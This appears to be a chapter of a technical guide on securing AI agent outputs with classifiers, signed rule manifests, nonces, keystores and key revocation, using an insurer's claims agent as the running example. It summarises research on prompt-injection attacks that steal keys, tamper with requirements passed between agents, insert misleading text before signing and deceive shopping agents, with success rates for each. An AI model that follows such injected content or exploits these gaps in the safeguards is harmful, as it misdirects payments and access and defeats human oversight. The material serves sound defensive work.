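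### Judging meaning against allowed behaviour

Where a rule concerns meaning, the developer has to choose a type of model and decide what to tell it. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how the ride-hailing company Uber made both choices for its customer-facing agents. They considered four ways of judging requests and replies:

| Method | How it decides | Classification performance | Performance across different agents | Effort to run |
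|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Compares the text with stored examples by numerical similarity | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Uses a model trained on examples for particular agents | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Hybrid | Uses similarity for clear cases and a language model for the rest | High | High | High |
| Language model | Reads a description of allowed and forbidden behaviour | High | High | Low |

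These are the researchers' ratings, not measurements. Embedding was the fastest method, but someone has to maintain a collection of examples for every agent. Uber chose the language model because a developer can adapt it to a new agent by changing the description.

The smallest model tested answered in 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The chosen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took 95 milliseconds and approved 99% to 100% of them, but it also approved 15% of a set of hostile requests.

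Pal and colleagues then varied the description. Their test contained about 2,000 messages to and from four fictional agents, for tasks such as banking and travel:

| What the model received | Overall accuracy | Off-topic messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 57.3% | About 3.7% |
| Refined list of allowed behaviour | 95.9% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
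| List of forbidden behaviour | 71.2% | 14.5% | Not compared here |
| Both lists | 94.9% | Not compared here | 8.2% |

The list of forbidden behaviour caught 87.2% of hostile messages but missed most off-topic ones, because such a list can't cover everything outside an agent's job. Checking messages against both lists, instead of only the list of allowed behaviour, more than doubled the false blocks and slightly lowered overall accuracy.

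The test favours the list of allowed behaviour because the researchers used that list to label the messages and reworded it after studying the model's mistakes. The result is still plausible for an agent with a narrow job. The insurer could list what a claims letter may do, such as explain a decision or ask for a missing document, and hold any letter that does something else. That would stop a letter offering investment advice, but not a misleading explanation of a claim, because it looks like permitted content.

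### Attaching a proof to the action

In all these systems, whoever relies on the result has to trust the program that ran the check or repeat the check themselves. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an action should instead carry a short cryptographic proof that it satisfies a formal rule. The recipient could verify the proof without trusting the agent or repeating the computation.

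The method first turns the rule into arithmetic. Zero stands for true and any positive number for false:

- "t equals u" becomes (t − u)².
- "A and B" becomes A + B, which is zero only if both are zero, since neither can be negative.
- "A or B" becomes A × B, which is zero if at least one of them is.

If the letter and the sheet state $4,200 but the payment is $4,700, the insurer's equal-sums rule gives (4,200 − 4,200)² + (4,200 − 4,700)² = 250,000. The result is positive, so the rule isn't met. For the payment limit, a range check gives 0 if the amount is within the limit and 1 if it isn't. An $8,000 payment with a valid approval passes because the range check gives 1 and the approval gives 0, and 1 × 0 = 0.

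A cryptographic proof system then produces a proof that the result is zero. The certificate contains this proof, the action, the public data needed for the check, and identifiers for the policy, the checking key and the system's settings. Some proof systems can keep the rest of the data secret. With one of these, the insurer could show its bank that a payment followed the rules without revealing the customer's file. Inside the insurer's own gate, evaluating the predicate directly would be simpler.

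This is only a proposal. Gabbay gives the mathematics for translating rules into arithmetic, but leaves it to later work to test the program that does the translation and to study how much computation it takes to produce proofs.

A valid proof covers only the rule as encoded. Gabbay notes that it does not show that the policy was well chosen, that the program that translates it is free of bugs, or that the proof system's settings were managed properly. The proof also shows only that some hidden data satisfy the rule. If the rule requires only an approval number, an invented one will satisfy it, so the rule has to require a claims manager's signature on the specific payment.

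## Building, signing and verifying the manifest

Once the insurer has written its rules, the gate needs to know that the rules it loads come from the claims department, that nobody has altered them and that they are still in force. The department therefore signs them as a rule manifest, and the gate checks the manifest before applying it. The whole procedure has nine steps:

1. Decide which fields the manifest contains.
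2. Write them in canonical form.
3. Compute the digest of the result.
4. Sign it with a key that the agent can't reach.
5. Send the manifest and its signature to the gate.
6. Verify the signature with the key that the gate expects.
7. Check that the manifest is current.
8. Refuse a single-use manifest or approval that the gate has seen before.
9. Replace keys regularly, and revoke a key at once if someone may have stolen it.

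### Fields and canonical form

The signature has to cover every field that affects a decision. *RFC 9421*, a specification for signing web messages, warns that an attacker can change any part outside the signature and the signature will still verify. If the insurer signed the payment limit but not the currency, someone could change the limit from 5,000 dollars to 5,000 pounds.

A small manifest for the insurer might look like this in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

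```
{
  "name": "claims-payment-rules",
  "version": 7,
  "issued": "2026-12-01T08:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-08T08:00:00Z",
  "max_payment": 5000,
  "currency": "USD",
  "approved_clauses": ["B2", "B7", "C1"],
  "canonical_form": "RFC 8785",
  "digest_method": "SHA-256"
}
```

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form for JSON, so that differences in field order and spacing no longer change the digest. It deletes spaces and line breaks between elements, sorts the fields by name, writes each number and special character in one fixed way, and encodes the result as UTF-8, a standard way of turning characters into bytes. The manifest becomes a single line:

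```
{"approved_clauses":["B2","B7","C1"],"canonical_form":"RFC 8785","currency":"USD","digest_method":"SHA-256","expires":"2026-12-08T08:00:00Z","issued":"2026-12-01T08:00:00Z","max_payment":5000,"name":"claims-payment-rules","version":7}
```

The signature covers this line, so it survives some changes to the original file and not others:

| Change to the file | Canonical form | Existing signature |
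|---|---|---|
| `currency` moves above `max_payment` | Same | Still valid |
| `5000` becomes `5e3`, another way to write the number | Same | Still valid |
| `5000` becomes `50000` | Different | Fails |
| `5000` becomes the text `"5000"` | Different | Fails |
| The clauses appear in another order | Different | Fails |

Raising the limit to 50,000 adds only one byte but produces a completely different digest. Whoever made the change would need the private key to create a matching signature.

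The last row may be surprising, because the order of the approved clauses doesn't matter to the insurer. The canonical form keeps list order because it can matter in other data, so the insurer should sort the clauses before signing.

Long numbers are more dangerous because many programs store JSON numbers with limited precision, and the canonical form has the same limit. The account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become 9007199254740992, so two different accounts would have the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. They also forbid two fields with the same name, since one program might read the first `max_payment` and another the second.

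The insurer could avoid canonicalisation by signing the file's exact bytes and having every program pass them on unchanged. That is simpler for a rule file that nobody edits after signing. A canonical form is more useful when databases and other programs store the manifest and write it out again.

### A shared secret or a key pair

There are two common ways to protect the manifest. *RFC 2104* (Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti, 1997) describes HMAC, which combines a digest function with a shared secret key. *RFC 8032 EdDSA* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies Ed25519, which uses a private key to sign and a public key to check the signature.

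| | HMAC | Ed25519 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sign | Anyone with the shared secret, including the gate | Only the holder of the private key |
| Who can check | Only someone with the shared secret | Anyone with the public key |
| What an intruder in the gate can do | Sign new rules that every other gate will accept | Read the public key, which can't sign anything |
| What an auditor learns | Somebody with the secret signed | The private key's holder signed |

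An intruder who controls the gate can disable it with either HMAC or Ed25519, but with Ed25519 the damage doesn't spread to the payment service or to other gates that check the same manifest. The insurer should therefore use a key pair for its rules. HMAC is adequate where one program both writes and checks the data, such as when a gate protects its own temporary files.

No model should see the private key or the shared secret. A model can repeat anything in its context, and prompt injection can make it do so. An agent with either one could also sign its own rules or approvals, so a valid signature would no longer show that anyone else had agreed to them.

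Storing the signing key in a file gives little protection if the agent has a tool for reading files. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested three models that tend to follow injected instructions. When the key was in an ordinary file, attacks obtained it in 8 of 36 runs. After the key was moved into a keystore, a device that signs data without ever releasing the key, none of the 36 attacks succeeded, because there was no key file to read.

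### Checking a manifest on arrival

Before a program acts on signed JSON, Rundgren and colleagues require it to confirm that the data are valid JSON within the restrictions above, that the fields follow the system's conventions, and that the signature is valid. If any check fails, the program must stop.

The gate must also check that a valid signature came from the right key, because an attacker can replace the insurer's signature with a valid one made with the attacker's own key. The gate therefore needs a list of which keys may sign what. For example, the claims department's key may sign rules, and a claims manager's key may sign approvals. The gate's own configuration should also fix the signature method, since an attacker who can choose the method may choose a weaker one.

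The signature on a content manifest covers only the letter's digest, so the gate must also recompute the digest from the letter and compare it with the one in the manifest. If the gate verifies only the signature, someone can replace the letter undetected by leaving the old digest in place.

A developer may turn off verification while debugging and forget to turn it back on. Valid manifests will still pass, so nobody will notice. The RFC Editor's specification advises testing with invalid signatures as well as valid ones.

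None of these checks reveals whether the manifest is out of date. TUF's *Security*, a guide from The Update Framework, a project that protects software updates, describes several ways in which genuine signed files can mislead a recipient. Three of them apply to the insurer:

- **An older version returns.** Version 6 of the rules may have allowed payments of $10,000, and its signature is still valid. The gate should remember the highest version it has accepted and refuse anything lower.
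- **A newer version never arrives.** If someone blocks version 8, the gate continues to apply version 7. The expiry date limits this to a week.
- **Versions that don't belong together are combined.** If the approved clauses are in a separate file, an old list could be used with new rules. The manifest should contain the digest of the list that belongs to it.

Because the manifest expires, somebody has to sign a new one every week even if the rules haven't changed. Otherwise the gate will have no valid rules on 8 December and, if it fails closed, will stop all payments. A longer validity period reduces that risk but lets an outdated rule stay in force for longer.

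### A signed manifest for every tool call

The insurer's rule manifest is signed once and applies to many claims. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi and colleagues instead sign a new manifest for each tool call. They designed the system for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It has six stages:

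1. A program turns the model's request into a manifest with the visible request, the details of the call and a timestamp.
2. A policy check evaluates the rules. If all of them are true, a protected component signs the manifest's digest. Otherwise the call gets no signature.
3. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs.
4. The system adds the manifest to a log in which later changes are detectable.
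5. It exports a short record for auditors.
6. It collects timings and other measurements.

The second stage uses the conjunction C(M) from the first section. Its rules check that the required fields are present, that the policy permits the tool and the requested access, that the timestamp is recent enough, and that the visible request matches the details of the call. A call should receive a signature only if it satisfies every rule.

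Jamshidi and colleagues tested batches of 100 to 50,000 manifests with three language models. They report that verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on edge devices, which are small computers near the source of the data. In four scenarios, including healthcare and finance, the system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of invalid manifests.

The complete system wrongly accepted 0.8% of invalid manifests. Removing only signing raised this to 18.7%, and removing only the canonical form raised it to 6.7%.

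These figures are hard to apply elsewhere. The experiment description does not identify any edge hardware, and the configuration table still has placeholders for the digest function, the signature method and the computer. The claim of near-linear scaling is based on comparing the number of manifests submitted with the number processed. This shows that the system kept up with its input, but not how long each manifest took to process.

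About one invalid manifest in a hundred passed, although deterministic checks should catch every expired or altered one. The paper doesn't explain these misses or give a rate of false blocks, which an insurer would need before sending real payments through such a system. The large batches were synthetic, and the tests did not cover whether correctly signed calls were the right ones to make.

### Using a manifest twice

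A signed payment manifest is valuable to an attacker even without the key. If the gate accepts an exact copy, the insurer pays the same claim twice. Jamshidi and colleagues give this bound on the probability that such a replay succeeds:

P ≤ ε / T

Here T is the period for which a manifest is valid, and ε is the uncertainty about time due to inaccurate clocks, network delay and verification time. The paper's example manifest is valid for 300 seconds, so an uncertainty of 3 seconds would give a bound of 3/300, or 1%.

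The bound falls as the manifest's validity period grows, reaching about 0.0035% at one day (86,400 seconds). But the real risk should rise, because an attacker then has a whole day to reuse the manifest.

The formula makes sense only for copies that arrive after the manifest has expired. An inaccurate clock might let one through, and the interval in which this could happen is a smaller share of a longer period. Even then, an attacker who can choose when to send a copy will not choose at random.

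A 300-second limit on the timestamp's age does not stop an attacker from resending a signed payment manifest. A copy that arrives ten seconds after the original has a valid signature and a recent timestamp, so the gate will accept each copy unless it has another check. An attacker who sends one copy per second could obtain up to 300 payments within the 300 seconds.

The threat model covers only reuse of a manifest outside its validity period, and the verification algorithm, as written, checks the signature but not whether the manifest has appeared before. In tests, the complete system detected 99.1% of replays, but only 22.8% without the time check, so most of the replayed manifests had probably expired.

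A one-time number, also called a nonce, prevents reuse within a manifest's validity period. The signer puts a different number in every manifest. The gate records the number from each manifest it accepts and rejects any later manifest that repeats one, even if the copy arrives a second later. The signature covers the number, so an attacker can't change it without invalidating the signature.

The gate has to check and record the number in one indivisible operation. Otherwise two copies that arrive together could both pass before the gate records the number. If the insurer runs several instances of the gate, they need a shared record.

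Expiry is still useful because the gate can delete a number once its manifest has expired, with a small allowance for inaccurate clocks. At 1,000 payments an hour and a validity of 300 seconds, the gate needs to store only about 83 numbers at a time.

The approval for an $8,000 payment needs a one-time number, because without one the agent could present the same approval for two payments to the same customer. The insurer's rule manifest doesn't need one, since the gate is supposed to use it for many claims.

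Sambrook and Sovio tested a related protection in their keystore, where each session begins with a single-use key. All 20 attempts to reuse a key failed. Their system also caps the number of signatures per session, at 15 in the tests, to limit the damage from an undetected fault.

### Replacing and revoking keys

Replacing the signing key regularly limits how long a stolen key is useful. The insurer can do this without interrupting payments by adding the new public key to the gate, signing the next manifest with the new private key, and removing the old public key once no current manifest depends on it.

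If the signing key is stolen, the insurer has to remove it immediately and sign the current rules again with a new one. It can't keep trusting manifests dated before the theft, because the thief can put any date on a forged one.

The gate's list of keys also needs protection, because anyone who can change it can approve their own key. In TUF, a root role determines which party may provide which files. The insurer could keep a root key offline and use it only to sign the list. TUF also recommends requiring several signatures, so that one stolen key isn't enough, and giving little authority to keys that programs use automatically. A program that signs thousands of payment manifests a day should therefore not be able to sign a new payment limit.

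Revoking a stolen key takes effect only when every part of the system has received the revocation. Until the gate receives it, the gate will accept manifests the thief signs with that key. If the signing program receives it after the gate does, the program will keep using the revoked key in the meantime and the gate will refuse legitimate payments.

Such delays were a major problem for Jamshidi and colleagues. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded, regardless of batch size. In the batch of 50,000, one key accounted for more than 7,400 revocation-related errors. The other of the system's two signing keys signed over 80% of that batch, so losing it would have stopped most of the work. An insurer should rehearse replacing a key before an emergency requires it.

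### When the exact output is known in advance

Sometimes the insurer already has the exact file that the agent should send, such as a standard booklet about claims. The manifest can then contain the file's digest instead of rules about its content. The gate computes the digest of the proposed file and releases the file only if the two digests match, so no classifier has to judge the wording.

Sambrook and Sovio's design uses this method to decide what the keystore may sign. Before the agent reads any outside material, the operator registers the SHA-256 digest of the intended document through a function the agent cannot access. When the agent later requests a signature, ordinary code compares the submitted document's digest with the registered one and rejects a mismatch in under a millisecond.

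The keystore kept the key safe, but the agent could still ask the device to sign the wrong document, and attacks got the wrong document signed in 18 of 108 runs. With the digest check and the other protections, none succeeded. When attempts to steal the key are included, the attack success rate fell from 18.1% of 144 runs to zero. With the protections on, the models also completed all ten legitimate tasks they attempted.

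The result of zero is largely due to the method, because two different documents will in practice never have the same digest. The attack tests mainly confirm that the software applies the check correctly. Sambrook and Sovio ran these tests on a software imitation of the keystore, but ran their functional tests on a real security chip as well. Signing took about 10 milliseconds with the imitation and 350 with the chip.

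The check works only if every request passes through it. If employees' own tools can use the same key directly, an agent that can run commands may be able to use it that way too. Sambrook and Sovio therefore require separate keys for people and agents.

A digest can't be used to check new text, because nobody can register it before the text exists. The agent writes the letter about the burst pipe, for example, only after reading the claim. In such cases the design requires a person to approve the request. In 60 test runs of this kind, attacks succeeded 56 times without this step and never with it. But no reviewer took part in these runs. The system refused the requests because they expired unanswered, so the result doesn't show whether a busy employee would notice the wrong document.

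The design also includes a language model that compares the user's request with facts such as the file's name. In tests where this model was the only protection, it blocked all 60 substituted files with unrelated names but none of the 60 with plausible names. Sambrook and Sovio use it only to spare reviewers some obvious cases.

For new text, the insurer needs a manifest that fixes rules. This gives a weaker guarantee than a digest, because many different letters can satisfy the same rules and some of them will be wrong. The insurer can combine the two methods by fixing whatever it knows in advance. Sambrook and Sovio suggest registering a payment's amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. The insurer doesn't yet know what the repair will cost, but it knows the customer's bank account, so it can fix the account exactly and use the payment limit and the rule about equal sums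 to constrain the amount.

Some rule manifests list permissions instead of conditions on the output. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes behaviour certificates, which declare the tools, files and other resources an agent may use. A developer can issue a certificate with the agent, or an organisation can inspect the agent and sign a certificate of its own. Code outside the model enforces the certificate while the agent runs, for example by letting the agent read certain files but not write any.

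In one example from Neelou and colleagues, a certificate makes an invoice-processing agent read-only, so a hidden instruction in an invoice can't make it schedule a payment. But the insurer's agent has to make payments, and a certificate that merely permits them would allow $42,000 as readily as $4,200. Neelou and colleagues report no measurements and warn that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security.

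## What signing protects: a controlled test with handoffs between agents

The insurer's claims department can write its rule manifest once, because the same rules apply to every claim. Other jobs have their own requirements. For example, an employee who asks an agent to set up access for a new supplier might list conditions that apply only to that supplier. A language model has to extract these requirements from the request before any program can sign them. If several agents share the work, the requirements also have to stay intact through each handoff, the message in which one agent passes the job to another.

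Chen and colleagues tested how much signing helps in such a system. A signed manifest combines a structured list of requirements, a check by ordinary code and a signature, and they measured what each contributes.

### The experiment

Four agents, all using the same language model, work through each request:

1. An orchestrator reads the request and writes the handoff. No other agent sees the request.
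2. Two workers receive the handoff, and each proposes values for its own settings.
3. A merger combines the proposals into a final decision.
4. In some versions, a check examines the decision. If it finds a violation, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If the check still finds one, the system refuses to act.

The 48 requests are synthetic and concern IT access, finance approvals and new vendors. Each includes three settings, two mandatory requirements, several preferences, six irrelevant sentences and a withdrawn draft rule.

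In one request, the agents decide whether to grant administrator access, require a security review and open a network connection for a vendor. Administrator access requires a review, and the connection must stay closed if there is a review. The team would like both the access and the connection, but the requirements don't allow both. If the second requirement is lost in a handoff, the agents can grant both without noticing a conflict. Every task contains a target requirement of this kind, which involves both workers' settings, so neither worker can satisfy it alone.

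Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of handoff:

| Handoff | What the other agents receive | Who checks the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | A summary in prose | Nobody |
| Structured | A JSON list of requirements | Nobody |
| Structured, with model checker | The same list | A language model |
| Unsigned manifest | A quotation and a predicate for each requirement | Code |
| Signed manifest | The same, with a signature | Code, after verifying the signature |
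| Ideal manifest | A signed manifest built from the correct requirements | Code, after verifying the signature |

For both the unsigned and signed manifests, the orchestrator writes the quotations and predicates. Code then drops any item whose quotation does not appear word for word in the request or whose predicate is malformed. The runs used HMAC with a single shared key. When Chen and colleagues later replayed all 832 recorded manifest checks with Ed25519 signatures, every verdict stayed the same.

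They ran each version under five conditions. In the first, nothing interferes. In the second, another model shortens the handoff to at most 120 words, as context-saving software might. The other three are attacks: someone alters the target requirement in transit, one worker receives a false tool result indicating that the requirement has changed, or the merger receives a false note that the requirement is only advisory.

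The test measures two kinds of decisions that the system carries out: unsafe commits, which violate at least one requirement in the original request, and conformant commits, which satisfy every requirement. A system that always refuses would look perfect if the test measured only unsafe commits. If it measured only conformant commits, a refusal, which a person can still resolve, would count as no better than granting access to the wrong vendor.

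### What the check and the signature each add

The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Across the three attacks, unsafe commits fell from 69.4% with structured handoffs to 9.0% with signed manifests. The table separates the results by condition to show where this improvement comes from. Each cell gives unsafe commits followed by conformant commits, and the remaining runs ended in a refusal or a technical failure.

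| Condition | Structured | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 56.2% / 43.8% | 14.6% / 47.9% | 14.6% / 43.8% |
| Shortened handoff | 56.2% / 43.8% | 14.6% / 41.7% | 14.6% / 43.8% |
| Requirement altered in transit | 91.7% / 8.3% | 79.2% / 4.2% | 0% / 0% |
| False tool result to a worker | 64.6% / 35.4% | 14.6% / 47.9% | 14.6% / 45.8% |
| False note to the merger | 52.1% / 47.9% | 12.5% / 45.8% | 12.5% / 43.8% |

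In four of the five conditions, signed and unsigned manifests led to unsafe commits at the same rate, so the improvement there came from the check by code. Structure alone did little to reduce unsafe commits. Without interference, they occurred in 56.2% of runs with structured handoffs and 62.5% of runs with free text.

Without interference, agents produced conformant commits in 43.8% of runs with either signed manifests or structured handoffs, so the check did not make them better at the task. The system with the check mostly refused to act when the system without it would have acted wrongly.

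The signature made a difference only when someone altered the requirement in transit. With an unsigned manifest, the code checked the decision against the altered requirement and approved it, which led to unsafe commits in 79.2% of runs. Signing the manifest reduced this to zero because the altered manifest failed verification. That result follows from how signatures work, so the test mainly confirms that the software applied them correctly.

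The protected system also got nothing done under this attack. It refused to act in 97.9% of runs and failed for technical reasons in the rest. For payments or access rights, a refusal is much better than obeying a forged rule, but an attacker who can alter the messages can still stop the work.

A signed manifest also has to arrive unchanged, since even a harmless rewording breaks the signature. In the test with shortened handoffs, the system rejected only 2.1% of signed manifests, but the model that shortened them had instructions to keep their format. Software that compresses messages more aggressively would probably cause more rejections.

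### Code compared with a language-model checker

In the runs with signed manifests, a language model also checked the merger's first decision. It had the same information as the code, but its verdict had no effect. Under the two attacks that used false tool output, 61 first decisions violated a requirement. The code flagged 78.7% of them and the model 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attack, the model raised 12 more false alarms than the code.

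When a language model made the final decision on structured handoffs, the unsafe commit rate across the three attacks was 29.2%, compared with 9.0% for signed manifests. Averaged over all conditions, the language model check also used 1.51 times as many tokens as structured handoffs without a check, while the unsigned manifest used 1.18 times as many. A better model or prompt might narrow the gap in unsafe commits, since Chen and colleagues tried only one prompt for the checker.

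The code evaluated predicates exactly but still missed 21.3% of the violations, because it compared each decision with the manifest, and some manifests omitted a requirement or stated it wrongly. With the ideal manifest, no condition produced unsafe commits, and conformant commits without interference rose from 43.8% to 60.4%.

Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, made a similar comparison for whole messages. Their system, which needs no keys, sends each message's digest over several routes and accepts the message only if more than half of them deliver the same digest. An attacker therefore has to control at least half of the routes to defeat it. With five routes, the developer has to make sure no single provider carries three.

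In one test, a language-model judge used 35 times as many tokens as the unprotected system, whereas MIRROR used no extra tokens. In another, the judge blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs on one agent framework but none on the other. These results suggest that a language model is a poor tool for detecting altered messages, but checking a digest can't replace judging the content. MIRROR assumes that the sending agent is honest, so if that agent has followed an injected instruction, MIRROR will still deliver its message unchanged. All the tested routes shared one backend, so the results don't show whether separate providers would be independent.

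### Two models that made fewer mistakes

Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 36 of the tasks with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-4-12b, which are also small open models:

| Model and handoff | Unsafe, no interference | Conformant, no interference | Unsafe, altered in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, structured | 2.8% | 97.2% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, signed manifest | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% |
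| gemma-4-12b, structured | 8.3% | 91.7% | 100% |
| gemma-4-12b, signed manifest | 16.7% | 77.8% | 0% |

Once again, signing stopped every altered requirement, while unsigned manifests led to unsafe commits in 50.0% and 91.7% of those runs. With gpt-oss-20b, using a language-model checker instead of signing left unsafe commits at 83.3%, the same as with no check, because the checker also received the altered list.

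Without an adversary, however, signed manifests did slightly worse than structured handoffs, by three tasks out of 36 for each model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this difference was statistically significant.

They attribute this to the code enforcing requirements that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. Suppose the manifest quotes the rule about the vendor's connection correctly, but its predicate requires the connection to be open for a review. The merger may read the quotation and correctly keep the connection closed. The code then reports a violation, and the merger opens the connection to satisfy the check. A structured handoff without a check would have left the connection closed.

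Conformant commits dropped for gpt-oss-20b because the orchestrator produced no usable manifest in 8 of the 36 tasks. The code either dropped every item or couldn't parse the model's output format. A developer could probably fix some of these failures.

How much a check helps therefore depends on how often the agents would make mistakes without it. Qwen3-8B made so many that even an imperfect manifest prevented a lot of harm. The other two models made few mistakes, and the errors in their manifests outweighed the mistakes the check caught. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, followed the same pattern in 12 tasks. Without interference, it made no unsafe commits with structured handoffs and one with signed manifests.

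Chen and colleagues didn't test any flagship models, so these percentages aren't a reliable guide to current systems. The protection against alteration in transit should still apply, because it doesn't depend on the model. The benefit of checking may shrink further as models improve, unless extraction improves too.

The tasks are also simpler than real requests. They have only two requirements, and code can check both exactly. A real request may have dozens, including some that no predicate can express, such as the rule that a letter must not mislead the customer. With longer requests, the orchestrator has more chances to leave something out, so extraction could be a bigger problem in practice than in this test.

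### Extraction is the point of trust

A signature protects the manifest only from changes made after signing, so the list of requirements must be correct before then. Qwen3-8B's manifests contained 85.1% of the actual requirements, and only 70.4% of the items they listed were correct. The most common error, recording a preference as mandatory, occurred in 54 of 139 items.

A missing requirement lets a forbidden decision through, while an extra one mostly causes needless refusals. Requiring each item to quote the request prevents neither error, because a preference wrongly listed as a requirement can still be quoted, and an omitted requirement leaves no quotation to check.

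*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports the same two kinds of error in a model that translated informal specifications. The model captured the main logic but often left out strict constraints and sometimes added plausible ones that were not in the text.

Errors in such a list can undo its protection even when nobody attacks the system. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs that contain private facts and limits on who may learn them. When GPT-5-mini had to summarise a conversation in 25 words, it kept nearly all the facts the next agent needed but lost many of the limits. A larger flagship model did the same.

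Wang and colleagues then gave each fact a label listing the people allowed to see it. With correct labels, GPT-5-mini leaked nothing in 48 tests. It leaked in 4 when 10% of the labels were wrong, in 11 when 30% were wrong, and in 44 when the permissions were reversed. The format was the same each time, so the protection depended on accurate labels. The correct labels came from the researchers' own annotations, and they do not settle how a program could produce them reliably.

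### Misleading text before the signature

An attacker can exploit this weakness by influencing what the orchestrator reads. Chen and colleagues added one misleading line to the request before extraction. With signed manifests, the rate of unsafe commits rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In all of these unsafe commits, the manifest was already corrupted when the code signed it.

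The signatures were valid because nobody had changed the manifests after signing. The quotation check didn't help either, because the added line was in the text the orchestrator received and so could be quoted. GPT-5.6-luna was no safer, with unsafe commits rising from 8.3% to 75.0% in its 12 tasks. The added lines followed three fixed templates that nobody had optimised, so a more determined attacker might do better.

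Chen and colleagues conclude that requirements should come only from text that the user demonstrably wrote, or that a person should confirm the extracted list before a program signs it. The insurer's rule manifest meets this standard because people in the claims department write it. If an agent instead worked out the payment limit from the claim file, a sentence in the plumber's invoice could change the limit, and the signature would protect the wrong number.

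### Checks before signing

Chen and colleagues also propose eight rules for the step between extraction and signing. They implemented six of them in ordinary code:

- Each item must quote a passage of the request that supports it.
- The passage must come from the user and not from forwarded material.
- An item may be mandatory only if the passage contains a word of obligation, such as "must" or "only".
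- Every sentence in the request that states an obligation must have a valid item in the manifest.
- An exception or condition must stay attached to the requirement it modifies.
- If any check fails, the program signs nothing and reports which check failed.

They did not test two of the rules: that a person must confirm requirements with irreversible effects, and that the signed file must record how the extraction was done so that others can repeat the checks.

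When applied to the recorded runs, the six checks stopped all 76 unsafe commits that had followed the misleading lines. All 76 manifests failed the search for obligations without an item, which would have caught them even without information about which text came from the user.

The checks also refused many requests that contained no misleading text. Some of those refusals did no harm, because the system would have acted wrongly or refused anyway:

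| Model | Benign requests refused | Would have been unsafe | Would have refused or failed anyway | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 of 48 (45.8%) | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 36 (11.1%) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| gemma-4-12b | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Only 5 of the 34 refusals prevented a correct result. But Qwen3-8B had few correct results that a refusal could block, and its conformant commits fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Most of its refusals happened because it had again recorded preferences as mandatory.

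The perfect score against misleading text is a best case, because Chen and colleagues designed the checks after seeing the attacks and drew part of the list of words that mark a sentence as not binding from the attack templates. The requests also all came from one generator that used the same sentence patterns. Real users may state an obligation without any of the listed words, as in "we can't afford more than $5,000", and an attacker may use wording that the lists don't contain. The checks also can't detect every wrong value in a predicate whose quotation is correct. They seem more useful for deciding which manifests a person should review than for guaranteeing that the others are right.

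### The same limit in signed payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf. It uses mandates, signed records of what the user authorised. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on limits in the mandates, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees, to restrict the damage.

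Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, examined what happens when a merchant's product listing misleads the agent before anyone signs. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The agent looks up another user's payment method. This happened in 90% of 50 tests.
- The signed cart differs from what the merchant displayed, for example in its price. This happened in 56% of 50 tests.
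- The agent chooses a more expensive product because of a false claim about the cheaper one. This happened in 73.3% of 90 tests.

The tests used Google's small Flash-Lite models, which AP2's sample agents use by default. The rates for the first two outcomes come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the misleading text, so they apply to a deliberate attack, not ordinary shopping.

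Code can prevent the first two outcomes. For the first, Louck and colleagues derive the account from the user's login instead of letting the agent choose it. For the second, they record each product and price as the merchant displays it. The payment goes through only if every line in the cart matches this record, the quantity is within the user's request, the total equals the sum of the lines, and the money goes to the merchant that displayed the product. These checks caused no false blocks in their tests.

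The same checks accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had changed the agent's choice. Each cart contained a product that the merchant displayed, at the displayed price, so the checks had no mismatch to find. The insurer's gate has the same weakness. If a plumber falsely claims on an invoice that a cheaper repair is impossible, the agent may put $4,700 in the letter, the sheet and the payment instruction. The three amounts agree and are under the payment limit, so the output can pass all four rules.

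Louck and colleagues handle this case by requiring the user to confirm the extra spending if the user has set no budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match. This rule flagged all 68 carts. Of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it also flagged all 16 without a stated budget and none of the 8 with one. Stating a budget therefore avoids the interruptions, but it also removes the warning about a bad choice within the budget. The rule also misses a bad choice that costs no more than the cheapest match, and it helps only if the user reads the question.

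The effect of false claims also depends on the model. They changed the decision in 23.3% to 73.3% of tests across 17 Google models, but in only 1.2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the merchant or suggest another option. An operator can test how a model handles false claims before choosing it, but protocol designers can't rely on the model to resist them because each company that uses the protocol picks its own.

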